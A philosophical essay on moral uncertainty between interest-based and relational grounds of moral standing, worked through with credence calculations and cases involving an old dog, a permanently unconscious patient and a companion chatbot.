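# Moral uncertainty about why a being matters: choosing between relational and interest-based grounds, or combining them

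## Two accounts of why a being matters morally

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it well that do not depend on anyone else's benefit. Many philosophers call this "moral status". Beating a dog may well wrong the dog itself, while the only wrong in wrecking a parked car is to people such as its owner. Philosophers disagree about the ground of moral standing, which is the fact that gives a being its standing. On interest-based views, a being has standing because it has interests, usually because it can feel or want things. On relational views, it has standing because of the relationships it has, or could have, with others.

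Many people find both accounts plausible and cannot settle on either. They are morally uncertain, but they still have to decide how to treat a sick pet, a patient who will never wake, or a farm animal. Often the uncertainty makes no difference, because both accounts support the same treatment. When money or time is short, the accounts can support different choices, and a person then needs a way to decide, such as acting on one account or giving weight to each.

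The last part of the definition of standing causes relational views most of their trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the reasons that make up a being's standing are impartial, meaning that every moral agent has them, even an intelligent Martian. A father therefore has at least two reasons not to kill his child. The child's standing gives him a reason that everyone shares, and being the father gives him a reason that only he has. Killing his own child might be worse than killing a stranger's, but it does not follow that the two children differ in standing, because the strength of a person's duty to a being is poor evidence of how much that being matters.

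### Interests as the ground

The philosopher David DeGrazia defends an interest-based view. In *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), he starts from the case of a person who torments a cat for fun. The harm to the cat is enough to make this wrong, so the cat matters in her own right. DeGrazia then defines a being as having moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and have them for that being's sake. He later restates "sake" in terms of interests, so that the being must have interests and the obligations must be based on them. Accepting this restatement as a definition rules out any ground for moral status that does not depend on interests. A person who is unsure between the two views should therefore keep to the wording about sakes, which leaves the question open.

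DeGrazia holds that all and only sentient beings have interests, meaning those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He counts satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring among these experiences, as well as bodily pleasure and pain. A plant needs water and a car needs oil, but neither has a point of view from which things can go well or badly.

The best argument for the view works by elimination. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in the chapter *Moral Status*, imagine someone who beats a bird to death. The bird was not attacking anyone. It has no owner, so the beating is not wrong because it damages property. Nobody will ever find out, so it is not wrong because it distresses people who care about animals. The beating is still wrong, and the only remaining explanation is the bird's own experience. The example is a strong objection to any theory that requires an existing tie, because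 the beating is wrong even though the bird has no such tie. It is a weaker objection to a theory that requires only a possible tie.

On this account, equal interests count equally, so the same amount of pain matters as much in a cat as in a person. This does not require treating cats and people alike, because a person usually loses far more than a cat by dying or being confined to one house.

Critics object that this still leaves some humans level with animals. An adult with a severe and permanent cognitive impairment and a dog with similar capacities have much the same interests, so an interest-based view gives them much the same standing, which most people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that differences in interests explain a good deal of the different treatment people think right, but they cannot explain it here, where the interests hardly differ. DeGrazia and Millum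 reply by casting doubt on the common ranking of humans above animals. Humans make the ranking and benefit from it, they have a long record of discounting those who seem unlike them, and animals can neither vote nor complain. This is a fair reason to distrust the low ranking of the dog, but exposing bias is evidently not enough to settle who has which rights. DeGrazia and Millum also hold that persons have rights which simpler sentient beings lack, because persons understand their lives as a kind of story, and they extend rights to certain other humans for separate reasons.

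Another objection is that the interest-based view ignores what people owe to their own children and animals. This objection is easier to answer, because someone who holds the view can also accept special duties. Like the father's second reason, these duties are obligations of a particular person, and they don't explain why the child or the dog matters at all.

### Relationships as the ground

Some relational theorists give relationships themselves the larger role, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is sufficient for full moral status, while Bonnie Steinbock holds that it only strengthens a status the being already has. Elizabeth Anderson appeals to membership in human society, which animals can share, together with a capacity for give and take with moral agents. These theories are attractive because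 almost nobody doubts that relationships create duties, and because they can explain, without relying entirely on species, why people protect infants and severely impaired adults.

One objection to this view is that moral standing must be impartial, giving reasons to everyone. If a baby matters because of its tie to other humans, a visiting Martian, who has no such tie, has no reason not to kill it. The theory then describes a special obligation rather than standing. DeGrazia and Millum also imagine a society in which nobody feels protective towards people with severe cognitive impairments. If these people have full standing because others protect them, they would lack it there, and harmful research on them would look permissible. A relational theorist can claim only to explain a strong right that holds against particular people, but this means giving up the claim to explain standing. The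 encyclopedia suggests that Warren Quinn's account of the rights of humanity may work like this. Kittay and Steinbock still claim to explain standing, but it remains unclear how a particular tie could produce reasons for everyone.

Thaddeus Metz, who draws on sub-Saharan African ethics, changes the theory to meet this difficulty. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, agrees that existing relationships are the wrong place to look, because they leave out the hermit, the prisoner in solitary confinement and the distant stranger. He appeals to a capacity. A being has standing to the extent that it is capable of a communal relationship with ordinary human beings, and such a relationship has two parts:

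- Identity, which means thinking of oneself and the other as a "we" and pursuing shared ends.
- Solidarity, which means helping the other for the other's sake and with sympathy.

A being that can both give and receive this kind of relationship has full moral status. A being that can only receive it, such as a dog, has partial status, and a rock, which can do neither, has none. Status depends on a being's nature, so temporary obstacles do not lower it. A creature that people fear, misunderstand or have never met could still be an object of communal relationship. Metz says explicitly, in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), that duties to animals do not depend on anyone choosing to care about them.

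Metz's theory draws support from fitting judgments that its rivals struggle to fit together. One is that a driver who must hit either a mouse or a person should hit the mouse, even though the mouse also matters morally. Another is that a severely impaired human ranks above an animal with the same inner abilities. On Metz's account, this is because people are more able to share a life with the human and care for him. But Metz still places that human below ordinary adults, which many will find nearly as hard to accept as the result he set out to avoid. Part of his evidence is also weak. He takes the fact that people do much more for severely impaired humans than for animals as a sign of greater capacity to care for them, but it might equally be a sign of habit.

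The usual objection to Metz is that he measures everything by human beings. Kai Horsthemke calls the theory anthropocentric and speciesist, and Metz responds in *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values* (2017). Motsamai Molefe presses the objection by imagining Martians who are as sociable as humans but cannot interact with them in any way. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz answers that humans could owe nothing to beings they cannot affect, though such beings might still have value and even dignity. That seems right for this case, but Molefe also imagines that humans have died out and Martians live on Earth among the goats and turtles. Metz concedes that these Martians could have duties to one another and to the animals, but says his theory covers only what human agents owe. The theory therefore includes the hermit but, as he acknowledges, does not establish a moral standing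 that binds every possible agent.

Metz thinks that only sentient beings can have moral standing on his theory. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, argues that Metz has misread his own theory on this point. If Metz is right, his theory and an interest-based one give moral standing to much the same beings and disagree mainly about why those beings matter and how much.

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh go further and reject the search for a qualifying property. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), they argue that standing arises in social practice. On their account, people meet an animal or a machine and respond to it as someone or as something, and only afterwards find in it the properties that seem to justify the response. Their strongest reason is that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, whereas everyone can see what part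 the being plays in a shared life, and people have to respond to it long before any theory of mind is complete.

The relational account faces two recurring objections. Henrik Sætra argues that it still depends on properties, since how people relate to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties play a part, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. The second objection is that the account is relativist, because if practice confers moral standing, a cruel practice can withhold it. They respond that a practice is a social fact with shared standards, which no individual can change at will. That answers the worry about instability, but a stable practice such as industrial farming can still be bad, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise industrial farming for treating animals as raw material. They base the criticism on the appeal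 that an animal makes to a person who actually faces it. I think this raises Sætra's question again, since it is unclear whether such an encounter can support the criticism without some reference to what the animal undergoes.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about grounds

A person can be unsure about a being's moral standing for two separate reasons. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out the usual reasoning as an argument: this entity has a certain property; anything with that property has a certain moral status; so this entity has that status. He thinks we can doubt both premises, but in different ways.

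Whether the entity has the property is a factual matter. To assess sentience, DeGrazia and Millum rely on behaviour, anatomy and evolutionary function. Fish show pain behaviour when a noxious chemical is put on their lips, and show less of it after morphine. Locusts keep feeding while being eaten, which counts against their feeling pain. DeGrazia and Millum find the evidence for sentience overwhelming in mammals and birds, fairly strong in bony fish and octopuses, and mixed in insects and crustaceans. More research could change these conclusions.

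Experiments of that sort don't bear on the other premise, because two people can agree about everything a dog feels and still disagree about whether feeling is what gives it moral standing. Uncertainty about that premise is moral uncertainty in the strict sense. Both kinds of doubt also arise for relational views, since one can wonder whether a given animal is capable of communal relationship and, separately, whether that capacity matters morally.

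Philosophers express either doubt as a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that crabs feel pain and 0.6 that sentience is the ground of standing. If the two questions are independent, her credence that a crab has standing because it is sentient is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Conclusive evidence that crabs feel pain would raise that figure only to 0.6, because her moral doubt about whether sentience is the ground of standing would remain.

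Credence in a ground is also different from the share of moral standing that the ground supplies. Someone with 0.6 credence in the interest-based view thinks it more likely than not that interests are the ground of a dog's standing. The claim that interests supply six tenths of that standing and relationships the rest is a separate theory, on which both grounds are real, and a person could be confident in it or doubt it.

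### The old dog case

In an invented example, a woman has a fixed sum of money and an old, ill dog that has lived with her for many years. She can pay for the full treatment, give the whole sum to a shelter for dogs she has never met, buy a cheaper treatment and send the shelter a smaller gift, or do nothing. The figures, also invented, show how strongly each view favours each option, on the assumption that a point means the same in both columns.

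| Option | Interest-based view | Relational view |
|---|---|---|
| Full treatment for the old dog | 5 | 9 |
| Whole sum to the shelter | 8 | 1 |
| Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

She has a credence of 0.6 in the interest-based view and 0.4 in the relational view. Those add up to 1, so she gives no credence to any third theory, including one that accepts both grounds. Dogs are mammals, and she has no serious doubt that all the dogs in question can suffer, so her uncertainty is only about what makes a being matter morally.

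The interest-based figures are based on the assumption that the money would relieve more suffering at the shelter than in one old dog. They leave out any special duty she may have as the dog's owner, which someone who holds the interest-based view could add as a separate reason. The relational figures are based on her years with the dog and her lack of history with the shelter animals. The two views rank different options first, and both rate dividing the money at 7, below their top option.

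The 1 in the relational column comes from a view based on actual ties. Metz would give the shelter more, because the unknown dogs are as capable of receiving human care and fellowship as the old one is. On his theory they have the same partial status, even though she has never met them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach gives no obvious figure, because so much depends on the place the shelter dogs have in her life and in the society around her.

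## When both accounts support the same treatment

Suppose there is no shelter, and the woman with the old dog can either pay for the full treatment or do nothing. Treatment scores 5 on the interest-based view and 9 on the relational view, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. She doesn't need to know which view is right or how likely each is, because treatment comes out ahead whether her credence in the interest-based view is 0.01, 0.6 or 0.99. She also doesn't have to assume that a point means the same on both views, since each view only has to rank treatment above doing nothing.

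In general, a person can leave open why a being matters when every theory she takes seriously ranks the same option highest. If the woman gave some credence to the view that animals have no standing, she would also have to consider what follows from that view, which might still support kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kant's argument that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it could lead them to mistreat human beings, which is a reason to treat a dog well for the sake of human beings.

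Once she can also give money to the shelter, the two views no longer rank the same option first. Both still rank doing nothing last, so she can rule that out. She can't rule out any of the other three options this way, because the two views rank every pair of them in opposite orders. Even where the views agree, whether she may add the two reasons together is a separate question.

### Two defences of leaving the reason open

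The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people are often wise to settle what to do without settling the deeper reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls the result an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on the outcome of a case and a modest explanation for it but need not agree on any general theory. For example, two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because she thinks humans have obligations to nature and the other because the species might one day provide a medicine.

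Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission wrote their guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by the punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to aim at deterrence, but nobody had data linking small differences in punishment to the prevention of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average of past sentences.

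Sunstein claims several advantages for such agreements that depend on living with people who disagree. Judges who avoid grand theories show respect for the losing side, which loses only one case. These advantages do little for a woman deciding alone at the vet's. But Sunstein also has in mind people who are unsure of their own starting points, and some of his other arguments apply to her. He argues that most people lack the time to work out a full theory, that any single theory is likely to be too crude, and that leaving the question open makes it easier to change one's mind. He adds that people can know something is true without knowing why, as they know that dropped objects fall. Similarly, she may know that she shouldn't leave the dog in pain without knowing why the dog matters.

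Environmental philosophers disagree about whether nature matters only for human beings or also for its own sake. In *Convergence and Contextualism*, the environmental philosopher Bryan Norton (1997) states his convergence hypothesis, which is that someone who takes into account the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable believer in nature's own value can also accept. This is a bolder claim than Sunstein's, because Sunstein says only that people often can agree on particular cases, whereas Norton predicts that these two camps will agree on policy. He treats this prediction as one that evidence could refute.

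In *Unity among Environmentalists?*, Minteer explains that Norton expects agreement because he thinks both sides value things that depend on healthy ecosystems in the long run. Duck hunters and birdwatchers, for example, both campaign to protect wetlands because neither group can have its birds without them. American law offers some further support. Minteer points out that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 refers to human health and welfare and contains no claim that nature matters for itself, yet philosophers who think it does presumably don't want the act repealed.

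However, they want more than the act provides. Minteer mentions a campaign to release elephants, cheetahs and lions in North America as stand-ins for its lost Ice Age animals, partly for the sake of the wild species themselves. Norton's best-known example also shows how an alliance can end. Two environmentalists work together to stop strip mining in a wilderness, which one regards as sacred and the other values for recreation. Once they have won, the second may join the local Chamber of Commerce in asking for a bigger car park, which the first opposes. Their values differed from the start, but they had no occasion to discover the consequences of that difference while they were fighting the mine.

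### What the reason still decides

People can agree that the woman should treat her dog but disagree about why. The reason for the duty still affects how great a burden it justifies, whether it outlasts the relationship, and whether it extends to strangers. It also affects whether another being may take the dog's place, who is wronged if she fails in the duty, and who can release her from it.

On the interest-based view, how much she should pay depends mainly on how much good the treatment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think death is not very bad for most animals, though on different grounds. Someone who agrees with them could have a strong reason to pay for pain relief and a weak one to pay for an operation that adds only a few months. On a relational view based on shared history, their years together justify spending more on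 this dog than on another that would benefit equally. Two people who agree that she should pay for a cheap treatment may therefore disagree about an expensive one.

Suppose instead that she moves abroad and leaves the dog with a neighbour. On the interest-based view, the dog matters as much as before, although the neighbour is now better placed to help. On a view based on present ties, she has weakened the dog's claim on her by leaving. A relational theorist can avoid this result by also counting past ties, but then has to explain how long those ties continue to count.

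If only actual ties count, a stray with the same illness has no claim on her, but on the interest-based view its pain matters as much as the old dog's. So people who agree about how to treat the old dog can still disagree about the stray.

The relational view sometimes gives a being more protection. If only total welfare matters, letting the old dog die painlessly and replacing it with a healthy puppy could be an improvement. If her history with this particular dog matters, no puppy can replace the dog. An interest-based theorist can also resist the exchange by holding that the puppy's gain does not make up for the old dog's loss. And a relational theorist might have to accept it if only the role of family pet counts, since a puppy can fill that role.

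If both views are theories of the dog's own standing, both imply that neglect would wrong the dog. But if the owner's reason for treating it is that her children love it, neglect would wrong the children, and they could release her from her duty by telling her they no longer mind, which the dog can't do. She and the vet may decide that treatment would only prolong the dog's suffering, but that is a judgment about what is good for the dog, and her duty to it remains.

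Katie McShane argues that reasons also affect how people should feel. She grants, for the sake of argument, that Norton's two camps would agree on every policy, but she thinks nobody can love a thing while believing that its value depends entirely on serving human interests. In *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, Norton (2008) replies that he loves wolves and his dog Max, and that human values include affection and loyalty as well as use. People with human-centred theories surely do love their dogs, but this doesn't show whether their love fits their theory. Similarly, if the woman sends the money to the shelter, how she should feel depends on why the old dog matters, because that determines whether she has let down a companion or merely been unable to help every dog that needed it.

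### A patient who will never wake

A hospital patient has permanently lost consciousness, and her husband and daughter visit every week. Most people would agree the staff should keep her clean and handle her gently. An interest-based theorist who thinks only sentient beings have interests may still hold that her earlier wishes bind others, much as a will does after death. A relational theorist can point out that she is still a wife and mother.

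There may also be good reasons to treat her well for other people's sake, whether or not she has any standing now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments for treating all human beings as if they had full moral status. A simple rule is harder to misread, and without one people might draw the line in the wrong place and mistreat vulnerable humans who do have that status. People who became careless with some patients might also become careless with others.

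The three kinds of reason support the same daily care and give different answers to the further questions.

| Question | Her earlier wishes | Her present family ties | Other people's sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much cost does the duty justify? | As much as her wishes can outweigh, set against the needs of conscious patients | As much as her place in the family warrants | Enough to keep the rule clear and the staff careful |
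| Does it survive if the family stops visiting? | Yes | It weakens or ends | Yes |
| Does it cover a patient with no family? | Yes, if he had similar wishes | No | Yes |
| Can better care for someone else make up for neglecting her? | No, because the wishes were hers | No, because nobody else has her place in the family | Perhaps, if it protects other people equally well |
| Whom does neglect wrong? | Her | Her and, separately, her family | Anyone who suffers as a result |
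| Who can release the staff? | Only she could, by leaving instructions | Perhaps her family | Nobody in particular |

Some relational theorists can reject the middle column. Kittay's view covers the patient with no visitors, since he is someone's child too. Some philosophers also hold that full moral status includes a strong reason to be treated fairly. If both patients have that status, the staff should not give one better care because her family is at the bedside.

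The question of release is likely to arise first in practice. If the husband asks the doctors to stop treatment, they need to know whether he is giving permission himself or reporting what his wife wanted. Doctors who have agreed on all her treatment so far may disagree about this.

Sunstein could reply that the hospital needs only a rule, not a theory. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without having worked out their views on punishment, and a hospital could likewise promise the same basic care to every permanently unconscious patient. This would probably work for washing and clean sheets, but it would work less well for the last bed in intensive care. Whoever wrote that rule would have to decide how much a family's ties count against a stranger's chance of recovery, which people can agree about daily care without ever deciding.

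### A companion chatbot

Suppose a man has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for two years, and the company that runs it plans to delete it. He believes the chatbot feels nothing, but he thinks the company should keep it running for existing users. On the interest-based view, the company should do so because those users would be unhappy to lose the chatbot, which has no standing itself. On the view Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) defend, the chatbot's part in his life could give it standing of its own.

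If only the users' interests count, the company may switch them to a newer model that they like just as well, and it may shut down the old model when the last user leaves. The man can release the company from its duty to him by closing his account. If the chatbot has standing through its relationship with him, the switch could wrong the chatbot even if he never noticed it, and he might not be able to release the company from its duty to the chatbot.

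There may also be an identical copy that nobody has ever talked to. On both views this copy has no standing, but that agreement depends on the man's belief that chatbots feel nothing. If he learned that they can suffer, the copy would have standing on the interest-based view, as would his companion, but it would still have none on a view based only on actual relationships.

Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, calls this the problem of social isolation and includes it among his objections to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots*, a 2026 chapter, similarly objects that their approach makes standing depend on human recognition and excludes AI systems that don't socialise. This is a serious difficulty for any view that grounds standing only in actual relationships, because beings nobody knows about are often those most in need of protection.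 Metz's theory largely avoids it by appealing to a capacity for relationship. The objection doesn't affect how the old dog should be treated, since it has had company for years, so a person could agree with a relational theorist about pets for a long time before noticing the problem.

The 2026 chapter also objects that people could exploit a social account of standing. Under such an account, a company could give a product moral standing by making users fond of it, then charge them to keep it running. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) explains why attachment is an unreliable guide to standing. People often misjudge how they should relate to others, and developers make this more likely by designing social AI to draw out moral responses. These systems display traits and copy ways of interacting that matter between people, or between people and animals. The article concludes that relational theorists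 need some further ground to tell which relationships properly confer standing.

The article adds that social AI is also a problem for theories based on traits. A chatbot that talks about being lonely can mislead someone who is looking for signs of feeling. But an interest-based theorist can at least say that the mistake would be believing the chatbot is lonely when it isn't. If people give a thing standing by responding to it as someone, it is less clear what their response could get wrong.

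A response isn't misplaced just because it comes from design. Breeders have selected dogs for friendliness and appealing looks, and nobody thinks a dog matters less for that reason. The obvious explanation is that the dog really can suffer, but that explanation appeals to the dog's interests. A relational theorist could answer that a relationship built on deception doesn't count, or that a genuine one has to go both ways. Either answer would provide another ground that doesn't refer to feelings, though the theorist would still have to explain why a one-sided relationship with an infant or an unconscious patient does count.

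### When the agreement is an accident

Some agreements depend on a fact that matters under only one of the theories and could easily change. Suppose the vet's clinic makes the full treatment much more effective, raising its score on the interest-based view from 5 to 8.5. Both views now rank it first, so the woman can ignore her doubt about grounds. If the shelter then finds a way to help more dogs with the same sum, the shelter's score might rise from 8 to 9, and the agreement would end even though her relationship with the old dog hadn't changed.

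The agreement that treatment is better than doing nothing is much safer, because the gap between the two options is wide on both views and the agreement would survive large changes in the facts. The two views also have something in common that explains the agreement. For instance, anyone who wants the woman to show her dog what Metz calls solidarity already wants her to relieve its pain. Norton makes the same kind of argument when he says that both camps depend on healthy ecosystems. But this common element supports caring for the dog and gives little guidance on how to divide money between dogs.

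Norton's critics doubt that even the agreement he predicts is as stable as he thinks. J. Baird Callicott calls the prediction "dead wrong". Brian Steverson, in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995), argues that Norton's way of making policy falls well short of establishing the hypothesis. As Norton summarises the objection, Steverson takes deep ecologists to hold that no species may ever go extinct, while Norton judges each case in context and so can't promise to protect every species. By 2008 Norton was calling the hypothesis a "patch" for people who still divide values into intrinsic and instrumental, and he looked forward to nobody needing it.

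Holmes Rolston makes a different complaint in *Converging versus reconstituting environmental ethics*. He thinks Norton keeps enlarging the human-centred goals until they match what the other side wants, and so wins only by "moving the goal posts". Theories of moral standing can be stretched in the same way. An interest-based theorist can add special duties to one's own pets, and a relational theorist can require only a capacity for ties instead of actual ties. Either change may improve the theory. But if someone changes a theory so that it supports a conclusion she already holds, that support adds no evidence for the conclusion.

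Two theories can also agree because the person applying them has made a mistake. A man who underestimates what pigs can feel, and has never had anything to do with one, may find that both views allow him to go on buying cheap pork. Coeckelbergh proposes comparing how people relate to pigs in the meat industry with how they relate to pets, which Mosakas notes is the closest he comes to showing how his approach works in practice. That comparison might make the man less comfortable, and so might evidence about pain in pigs, but the agreement between the two views gives him no reason to look for either. Sunstein makes a similar point about the Sentencing Commission. By starting from past sentences, its members avoided a dispute about theory, but they may also have carried over the ignorance and prejudice of the judges who passed those sentences.

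## Theories that accept both grounds at once

Interests and relationships could each be enough to give a being standing, although the woman with the old dog has so far assumed that only one of the two accounts can be true. Many countries grant citizenship both to people born there and to the children of citizens living abroad, and these rules would conflict only if each were the only way to become a citizen. Likewise, interests and relationships can't each be the only ground of standing if anything has standing at all, but they can both be grounds.

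Arguments about the two accounts often support less than they seem to. DeGrazia and Millum's case of the beaten bird supports the claim that interests are enough, but it doesn't show that a relationship could never be enough. The objection about beings nobody has met defeats only the claim that actual relationships are the sole ground. Someone who accepts both grounds can agree that an unknown being matters because it can suffer. But she still has to explain how a relationship could give standing to something with no interests, such as the companion chatbot. She also faces the worry about companies that manufacture attachment.

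Philosophers call this position pluralism. The woman isn't a pluralist, because she thinks only one ground is real and doesn't know which.

### Adding grounds and averaging over theories

Let I stand for how strongly interests favour an option, and R for how strongly relationships favour it. If both grounds are real and each counts in full, the value of the option is

I + R − overlap

where the overlap is anything that both scores include, such as the relief of the dog's pain, which she should count only once. If only one ground is real, and she has a credence of p that it is interests, she can allow for her doubt by averaging:

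pI + (1 − p)R

With her credence of 0.6 in the interest-based view, the two formulas give these results.

| Option | Only one ground is real | Both grounds are real, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full treatment for the old dog | 6.6 | 14 |
| Whole sum to the shelter | 5.2 | 9 |
| Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift | 7 | 14 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Averaging favours dividing the money. Adding produces a tie between dividing it and paying for the full treatment, and the overlap could break the tie either way.

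Adding the scores when only one ground is real is like expecting £20 from a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and £10 for tails. Suppose she has promised to repay a friend the same sum this week, and repaying him scores 10 on every theory, because that duty has nothing to do with why dogs matter. The best she can do for any dog scores 8 on the interest-based view and 9 on the relational view, so she should repay the friend whichever view is true. If both grounds are real, helping the dog scores 14, and she should make the friend wait unless the overlap takes off more than 4 points. If she adds the scores while believing that only one ground is real, she may therefore break her promise even though she ought to keep it on either theory she takes seriously. A convinced pluralist who averages the scores makes the opposite mistake and gives too little weight to helping the dog.

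A pluralist who gives interests a weight of 0.6 and relationships a weight of 0.4 gets the same totals as the averages in the table. But if a good argument showed that interests are the only ground, the uncertain woman would raise her credence in that view to 1 and send the whole sum to the shelter, while the pluralist would have to give up pluralism.

Someone who is unsure whether both grounds are real can treat pluralism as a third theory with its own credence. Suppose the woman gives it 0.25 and divides the rest in the same proportion as before, which leaves 0.45 for interests as the only ground and 0.30 for relationships as the only ground. If the two grounds don't overlap, the full treatment scores 0.45 × 5 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.25 × 14, or 8.45. Dividing the money scores 8.75 and the shelter 6.15. Repaying the friend still scores highest, at 10, and would until her credence in pluralism passed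 three sevenths, or about 0.43.

A shorter calculation gives the same figures. Her credence that interests are a ground, alone or with relationships, is 0.45 + 0.25, or 0.70. Her credence that relationships are a ground is 0.55, and 0.70 × 5 + 0.55 × 9 is again 8.45. These credences can add up to more than 1 because the two claims can both be true.

Relationships may also strengthen the standing a being already has without being able to create it, as Bonnie Steinbock holds about being someone's child. Suppose that keeping the companion chatbot running for its own sake scores 5 on the relational view and 0 on the interest-based view. With a credence of 0.4 in the relational view, the weighted average is 2. The score is 5 under a pluralism in which relationships are enough for standing, but 0 under one in which they only strengthen it, because the chatbot has no standing to strengthen. The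 old dog has standing apart from its relationships, so both kinds of pluralism could give it the same total.

### Warren's seven principles

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren (1997) argues that no single property can serve as the criterion of moral status. She proposes seven principles, three based on a being's own properties and four on its relations to other things.

| Principle | What it requires, in brief | Basis |
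|---|---|---|
| Respect for life | Do not harm living things without good reason | Intrinsic |
| Anti-cruelty | Do not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless an important goal leaves no other way | Intrinsic |
| Agent's rights | Give all moral agents full and equal basic rights | Intrinsic |
| Human rights | Give the same rights to sentient humans who are not moral agents, as far as their capacities allow | Relational |
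| Ecological | Give more protection to things that matter to their ecosystems | Relational |
| Interspecific | Give more protection to animals that belong to communities shared with humans | Relational |
| Transitivity of respect | Respect other people's views about what has status, where this is feasible and permissible | Relational |

The anti-cruelty principle covers all the dogs in the woman's choice, and the old dog clearly belongs to a shared community as well. The shelter dogs may belong to one too, since people have bred and kept dogs for thousands of years. Warren would therefore probably give the shelter more than 1 in the relational column. She also holds that promises and personal relationships create obligations separate from status. The woman's years with the old dog could therefore give her a strong duty to it without giving it a higher status than other pets.

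Warren combines the principles by having them limit one another. A person may kill a plant for a good reason if the reason doesn't violate any of the other six principles. The interspecific principle applies only within the limits set by the earlier ones, so fondness for a pet can't justify cruelty to another animal. These limits can settle many conflicts about harm. They help the woman less, because keeping her money from the shelter isn't cruelty to the dogs there, and no principle determines how much more we owe a companion animal.

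Warren's seven principles may look ad hoc, as if she had added one for every judgment that the others failed to explain. In a passage that Mosakas quotes with approval, she replies that a moral theory has to fit the considered judgments that people can't reasonably give up, and that if no single-criterion theory does, we have to accept a less simple one. This is a fair defence of having several principles, but it doesn't show where to stop adding them. *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status*, a blog post on her theory, suggests that the four relational principles are linked because each gives a thing status for its relationship to something that has value in itself. That would make the list more orderly, but a dog that mattered only because of its tie to a valuable human would hardly matter for its own sake.

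Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, argues against Warren's belief that moral status has an upper limit. On Warren's view, a being's status rises with its morally relevant properties up to a threshold, after which further properties make no difference. A chimpanzee can therefore matter more than a mouse while all normal adult humans matter equally. For pluralists, the threshold also means that a second ground cannot raise the status of a being that already has full status.

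Warren defends full status partly on practical grounds, arguing that few people could hope to live well without the rights that come with it. Lovering objects that this contradicts her own definition, under which a being with status matters in its own right and not merely because protecting it benefits others. He adds that a racist could use the same kind of argument to reserve full status for white people, by claiming that this would help them flourish.

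Warren might reply that practical arguments may never override principles that rest on intrinsic properties, such as the equal rights of all moral agents. Lovering doubts that she can make this reply, because she often rejects rival theories for their practical consequences. He also thinks it would still let a racist confer full moral status on white infants only. By Warren's own account, infants and people with severe cognitive impairments can't get that status from their intrinsic properties alone, so the racist wouldn't be overriding any principle that rests on those properties.

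Warren might answer that this policy would wrong the parents of all the other infants, who are moral agents with equal rights. But then she would be protecting those infants for their parents' sake, which brings back the first objection. The difficulty comes from using social benefit as a ground. A pluralist can avoid much of it by appealing to the infant's own sentience and membership of the human community, neither of which depends on whether recognising it is useful.

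Lovering also imagines that one of two adults must suffer, and that they differ only in that one belongs to your family. If both have full status and family membership adds nothing, he argues, the only fair method is a coin toss, which seems wrong. This objection is weaker, since Warren can explain the preference by a special duty to family. Lovering also imagines a being whose morally relevant properties are millions of times greater than a human's. He thinks it would be strange to toss a coin between this being and one at the human level, but people who care about equality may be less sure.

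### Making relationships part of standing

People treat pet mice as companions, laboratory mice as experimental subjects and mice in the kitchen as pests, although all three have much the same capacities. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, accepts that capacities are fundamental but argues that relationships can also be part of a being's moral status. He argues against Jeff McMahan's assumption that only a being's intrinsic properties can give reasons to everyone.

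Delon points out that consistency requires only that beings with different status differ in some relevant way, and a relationship could be such a difference. Relationships can affect value, as when a painting's history makes it precious and gives everyone a reason not to destroy it. He admits that this isn't enough, because a painting can't be better or worse off and nobody owes anything to the *Mona Lisa*. He needs relationships that give everyone a reason to act for the being's own sake, and he finds two sources of them.

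Delon first appeals to reasonable partiality. A parent has a special reason to care for her own child, but she can't do it without schools, hospitals and people who recognise that she puts her child first. Delon infers that everyone has a reason to let parents and pet owners act on their special duties. He thinks people owe this to the child or pet as well as to the parent or owner, so a neighbour who stopped the woman from taking her old dog to the vet would wrong the dog too. This partly answers the objection about the visiting Martian, because the Martian also has a reason not to get in her way. But the Martian has no reason to prefer this dog to another, and an interest-based theorist could explain the neighbour's wrong entirely by the dog's pain and the woman's special duty.

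Delon's other source is vulnerability. A being's vulnerability depends on its surroundings as well as its body, so two animals with identical bodies can differ in how easily they come to harm. Breeders have made farm and laboratory animals dependent on people, and scientists engineered one strain of mouse to develop cancer. He holds that such vulnerability gives everyone a reason to protect these animals for their own sake, which meets the demand for impartial reasons more directly than partiality does.

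However, vulnerability matters because a vulnerable being is likely to suffer or lose something, which sounds like a point about its interests. Delon says that the two sides of standing interact. Capacities affect which relationships an animal can have, and living with people can strengthen its needs and expectations. This interaction makes his combination principled because it explains how the grounds fit together, but it also makes them less independent. If the old dog's dependence matters only because the dog will suffer more without the woman, the interest score I already includes that suffering, and a separate score for dependence would wrongly count it twice.

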